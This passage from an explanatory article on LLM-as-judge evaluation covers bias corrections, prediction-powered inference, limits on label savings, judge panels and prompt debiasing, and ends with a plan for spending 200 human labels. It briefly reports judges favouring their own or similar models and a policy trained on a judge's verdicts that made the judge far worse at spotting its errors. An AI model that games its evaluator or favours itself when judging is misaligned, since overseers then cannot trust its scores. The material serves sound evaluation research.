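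The researchers simulated a judge with these error rates, using 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. The usual 95% interval around the raw score hardly ever contained the true rate, while the interval around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time. They also tried the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini judging six older models. They estimated the error rates from a tenth of the votes and tested the correction on the rest. The correction removed most of the bias for all six models, but the intervals for their win rates were still 18 to 27 points wide.

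The formula is of little use when the judge is barely better than guessing. Sensitivity and specificity then add up to only slightly more than 1. Because the formula divides by their sum minus 1, which is close to zero, small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result.

### Separate error rates for each generator

A judge that favours one model has different error rates for different models. Suppose two models both truly pass 60% of items and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but the judge wrongly passes more of the failures from the model it is related to.

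| | Judge's relative | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Judge's raw score | 70% | 62% |
| Corrected with the average specificity, 0.7 | 67% | 53% |
| Corrected with each model's own specificity | 60% | 60% |

Correcting with the average specificity widens the false gap from 8 points to 13, because dividing by 0.9 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.6, increases any gap between two scores by two thirds, whatever caused it. Applying the same error rates to both models also never changes their order, so it can't undo a judge's preference for one of them. The developer has to estimate the rates separately for each generator.

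Real differences can be larger than in this example. On programming tests, GPT-5 had a specificity of 0.62 when judging its own outputs and 0.98 when judging those of unrelated models.

Error rates can also vary with the kind of output. A judge might miss more mistakes in long programs than in short ones, so its average rates would be wrong for a test with mostly long programs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and includes a version that lets them differ between groups of outputs, though each extra group needs its own human labels.

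A judge's measured error rates may no longer apply after a policy is trained on its verdicts. When Zhou trained a policy this way, the judge's specificity on the policy's answers fell from about 0.35 to 0.09.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. They developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions, such as protein structures, and few real measurements. The same method works for judges. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the judge labels both the sample and the rest:

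estimate = (judge's average on the rest) + (average of human label minus judge's label on the sample)

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 outputs from a related model. Human raters accept 120 of another 200 outputs, and the judge accepts 140 of the same 200. The average difference is (120 − 140)/200, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 60%.

The estimate is unbiased because the judge overrates the random sample by the same amount, on average, as the other outputs. Adding the difference therefore cancels the error, whether it comes from self-preference, a bias towards long answers or anything else. This holds however inaccurate the judge is, but only if the sample is random. If people label only the hardest outputs, the difference will reflect the judge's error on those rather than on all outputs.

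The precision depends on how much the differences vary from one output to the next. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the judge's labels / N)

where n is the number of human labels and N is the number of outputs that only the judge labelled. The second term almost disappears when N is large. If the judge nearly always matches people, most of the differences are zero, and 200 labels are enough to estimate their average precisely. If it often disagrees, the differences can vary more than the human labels themselves, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

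A refinement avoids that outcome by weighting the judge's labels, with a weight of zero when they contain no useful information. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. The next table applies each method to the model related to the judge, using 200 human labels and 10,000 further outputs that only the judge labelled.

| Method | Margin of error |
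|---|---|
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±10.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±5.8 points |

In this example, correcting for sensitivity and specificity is worse than using the human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that if a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, its accuracy must be above about 85% for the correction to improve on human labels alone. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps only when the true rate of good outputs is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the judging was easier.

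Lee, Zeng and colleagues still prefer the older correction because it can remain valid when the labels come from a different batch of outputs. Suppose a developer labels answers from a model that is right 60% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge accepts 66% of the answers, 6 points too many. A new version of the model is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 78% of its answers. Subtracting the same 6 points gives 72%, which is too low, while the older correction uses the error rates from the first batch and gives the correct 80%.

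However, that result assumes the judge spots the new version's mistakes as well as it spotted the old one's. If the new version makes subtler mistakes, both methods will be wrong. A fresh random sample of labels avoids the problem.

Some outputs can have a higher chance than others of being selected for the sample. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami and colleagues, 2023) shows how social scientists can draw valid conclusions from AI annotations with any kind of bias, as long as they control each document's probability of receiving a human label. A researcher could, for example, have people label half of the documents that a model marked as hate speech and a tenth of the others. Each human label in the first group would count for two documents, and each in the second for ten.

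### How many labels a judge can save

The amount of human labelling that a judge can replace has a limit. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that no unbiased method of combining a random sample of human labels with a judge's yes-or-no verdicts can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight reaches this limit when the judge has labelled a very large number of outputs. If r is 0.5, 200 human labels are worth at most 267. If r is 0.9, they are worth up to about 1,050.

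The researchers then considered a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates, meaning that it agrees with the human labels no more often than the model gives a good answer. In that case r² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. A developer with 200 labels can't get more precision than 400 labels would give, even if the judge labels a million outputs.

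For example, suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and a judge makes 100 mistakes in grading them. If the judge accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, r² is only about 0.2, and 200 labels are worth 250. If it rejects every wrong answer but also 100 right ones, the 200 labels are worth 360. If it accepts everything, it adds no information.

High agreement doesn't ensure that raw scores rank models correctly either, since a judge's errors may all favour one model. Dorner and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the judge reverses the whole ranking. The judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every competing model is right wherever the judge is right. The models can then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. A model loses a mark for each of those it answers correctly, so the best model comes last.

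In experiments with models from 2024, the savings were usually well below the limit. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the best possible gain was always less than a factor of two. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain slightly.

The limit is looser when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could make each human label worth up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many could make it worth up to 20. Judges are more likely to be that accurate when they have a reference answer, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Developers of the strongest models often have neither advantage on open-ended tasks, so they will need nearly as many human labels as before.

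### Panels of judges

Adding model judges costs far less than adding human raters. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges checked answers to factual questions against a reference. The panel agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4 did on three datasets, with kappas of 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87 against GPT-4's 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. The panel's ranking of chatbots was also closer to the human ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 against GPT-4's 0.67, and the panel cost about an eighth to a seventh as much.

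Part of the panel's advantage over GPT-4 came from a poor GPT-4 prompt. Adding an instruction not to overthink raised GPT-4's kappa on the first dataset from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel was hardly better than its best member, with a lead of 0.01 or less on two datasets and a slightly lower kappa than Haiku on the third. But it did reduce the effect of its members' individual preferences. On a set of harder questions, the panel's errors in scoring different models had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

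A panel's value depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two of the three main datasets, they had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

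effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their mistakes. On the main dataset, c was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/c, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

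The panel was right on 72% of these items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more weight to accurate judges, or estimating their error rates from the pattern of votes, recovered at most 11% of what the panel had lost through shared mistakes.

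The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, since Kohli identified that judge from the same labels used to score it. Without human labels, a developer wouldn't know which judge to choose, and a panel would be a reasonable way to avoid choosing a bad one. Some of the shared "mistakes" may be defensible readings of unclear sentences, and human labellers' errors were correlated too, though much less. But the panel was also worth only two votes on RewardBench's pairs of answers, so unclear sentences can't fully explain the shared errors.

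More judges don't solve the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same three sources of items and found that they were still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by this measure. The panel did somewhat better at reproducing the whole spread of human opinion, such as 60% for one label and 40% for another, coming as close to the human distribution as two to four randomly chosen people would.

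Choosing the panel's members well helped a little. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two that duplicated other strong models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. This made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more varied by their measure, but raised its accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. Choosing the swaps also required human labels, because nobody can tell which mistakes two judges share without knowing which verdicts are wrong.

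Leading models may be becoming less useful as independent judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. Their similarity measure resembles kappa but adjusts chance agreement for each model's accuracy, so two strong models don't count as similar just because both are usually right.

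Nine judges marked answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers, and every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it in this way. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate when the questions were multiple-choice, at 51% against 41%. After adjusting for accuracy, the researchers still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and scores. Leaving the judge's own model out of a ranking is therefore not enough, because the judge may still favour similar models.

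A panel works best against a preference that only one member has, which is why the five-family panel in Pombal and colleagues' experiment reduced GPT-5's self-preference. It does much less against mistakes that most members share, which is why Zhou's strict panel still accepted so many wrong answers.

### Pulling judges towards their consensus

If several judges disagree, a developer can adjust each one's scores to be closer to the average. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to do this without human labels. Each judge compares pairs of answers, and the results feed into an Elo rating for each model, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The network adjusts how much each comparison affects the ratings, based on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer. It is trained to bring every judge closer to the consensus.

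The method reduced disagreement between judges by up to 63%, but the researchers trained it to do that. Better evidence is that, on 100 new prompts with human annotations, the judges' average correlation with people rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the adjustment, judges' ratings of their own models ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above.

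The consensus is more accurate than its members when their biases cancel out. If one judge scores a model 10 points too low, another scores it correctly and a third scores it 10 points too high, their average is right, and moving all three scores to it removes the bias. If the judges instead overrate the model by 0, 10 and 20 points, the average is 10 points too high. Moving all three scores to that average makes the judges agree but leaves their total bias unchanged, and the judge that was accurate now overrates the model by 10 points.

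Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may make a well-calibrated judge slightly less accurate, and that it may reinforce a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers. The judges' ratings alone would not reveal a reinforced bias, because agreement would rise whether the method reduced the bias or strengthened it. The human annotations suggest that the biases mostly cancelled out in this experiment, but a developer with a different set of judges would need new human annotations to check. A plain average of the judges' ratings may give much of the same benefit without any training, so the adjusted ratings would be worth comparing with it.

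### Changing how the judge decides

A developer can also try to make a single judge fairer by changing its prompt. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) first had judges score each answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The judges then compared two answers side by side and picked the better one on each quality, and the answer picked on most of the five won. The idea is that a familiar style can easily raise all five scores at once but is less likely to decide five separate choices. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% among the judges with a clear bias.

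About two thirds of the bias therefore remained. LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased of the 20 models tested, had chosen its own answer 31 points more often than a baseline rate. An average reduction would leave it with a bias of about 21 points.

The direction of the bias also differed between models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers 23 points less often than the baseline. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every judge's score for itself would therefore make many scores less accurate.

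These figures rely on two other AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide which answers were equally good, so they have the same weakness as other measures that use models as the reference. The baseline also fails to remove style preferences. It is the rate at which a judge picks a designated answer from a pair written by two other models. Either answer can be the designated one, so a preference for long answers, for example, averages out in the baseline, and a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

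Yang and colleagues' remedy also replaced separate scores with pairwise comparisons, the format in which Pombal and colleagues found the most self-preference. Splitting the decision into five parts may explain the difference in results, but a developer should test both formats before relying on either.

Another option is to remove the influence of a particular feature, usually length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this can make a judge less accurate. In the SummEval data, experts tended to score longer summaries higher (a correlation of 0.79), and correcting the judge for length made it worse at finding the best ones. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, the same correction reduced the share of the top two answers that the judge found from 0.58 to 0.52, though GPT-4's ranking may itself be biased towards detail. The correction helped on LLMBar, where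 people didn't rate longer answers higher. A developer therefore needs some human labels to find out whether a feature is a bias or part of what people value.

### Spending 200 human labels

Suppose a developer wants to compare a new model with a competitor and can afford 200 human labels.

1. Decide what the labels have to show. With 100 labels for each model, people's verdicts alone would put each pass rate within about 10 points. If the only question is which model people prefer, 200 direct comparisons would put the win rate within about 7. If the judge will also supply rewards for training, keep half of the labels for the trained model, because the judge's error rates may change.
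2. Choose the judge and finish its prompt before using any of the 200 labels. The judge should come from a different family than both models and any known teachers. Give it reference answers if they exist. If a task has a definite answer, have the judge commit to its own before it compares. Tune the prompt on older examples instead.
3. Draw the outputs at random from those the judge will score, and take the same number from each model. Label each output once, because 200 outputs with one label each usually say more about an average than 67 with three. (The AltRA-Test needs three labels per output, and would typically require more than 300 in total.) The raters should not see the judge's verdicts or the models' names.
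4. Compare the judge's verdicts with the human labels separately for each model. In the earlier example, the judge's specificity was 0.6 for one model and 0.8 for the other. With about 40 failures from each, a standard test would detect that difference only about half the time. A difference that isn't statistically significant is therefore no reason to combine the two models' error rates.
5. Run the judge on all the remaining outputs and use prediction-powered inference, again separately for each model. For direct comparisons, apply it to the win rate. Report the result beside the estimate from human labels alone, with a margin of error for both. If the judge doesn't make the margin clearly smaller, use the human estimate.
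6. Read the cases where the judge and the raters disagree to learn what the judge misses, but don't change only those labels. Correcting human mistakes only where the judge objected would leave the mistakes they share in place and make the judge look more accurate than it is. If the labels seem unreliable, have a second person recheck a random sample of all of them.
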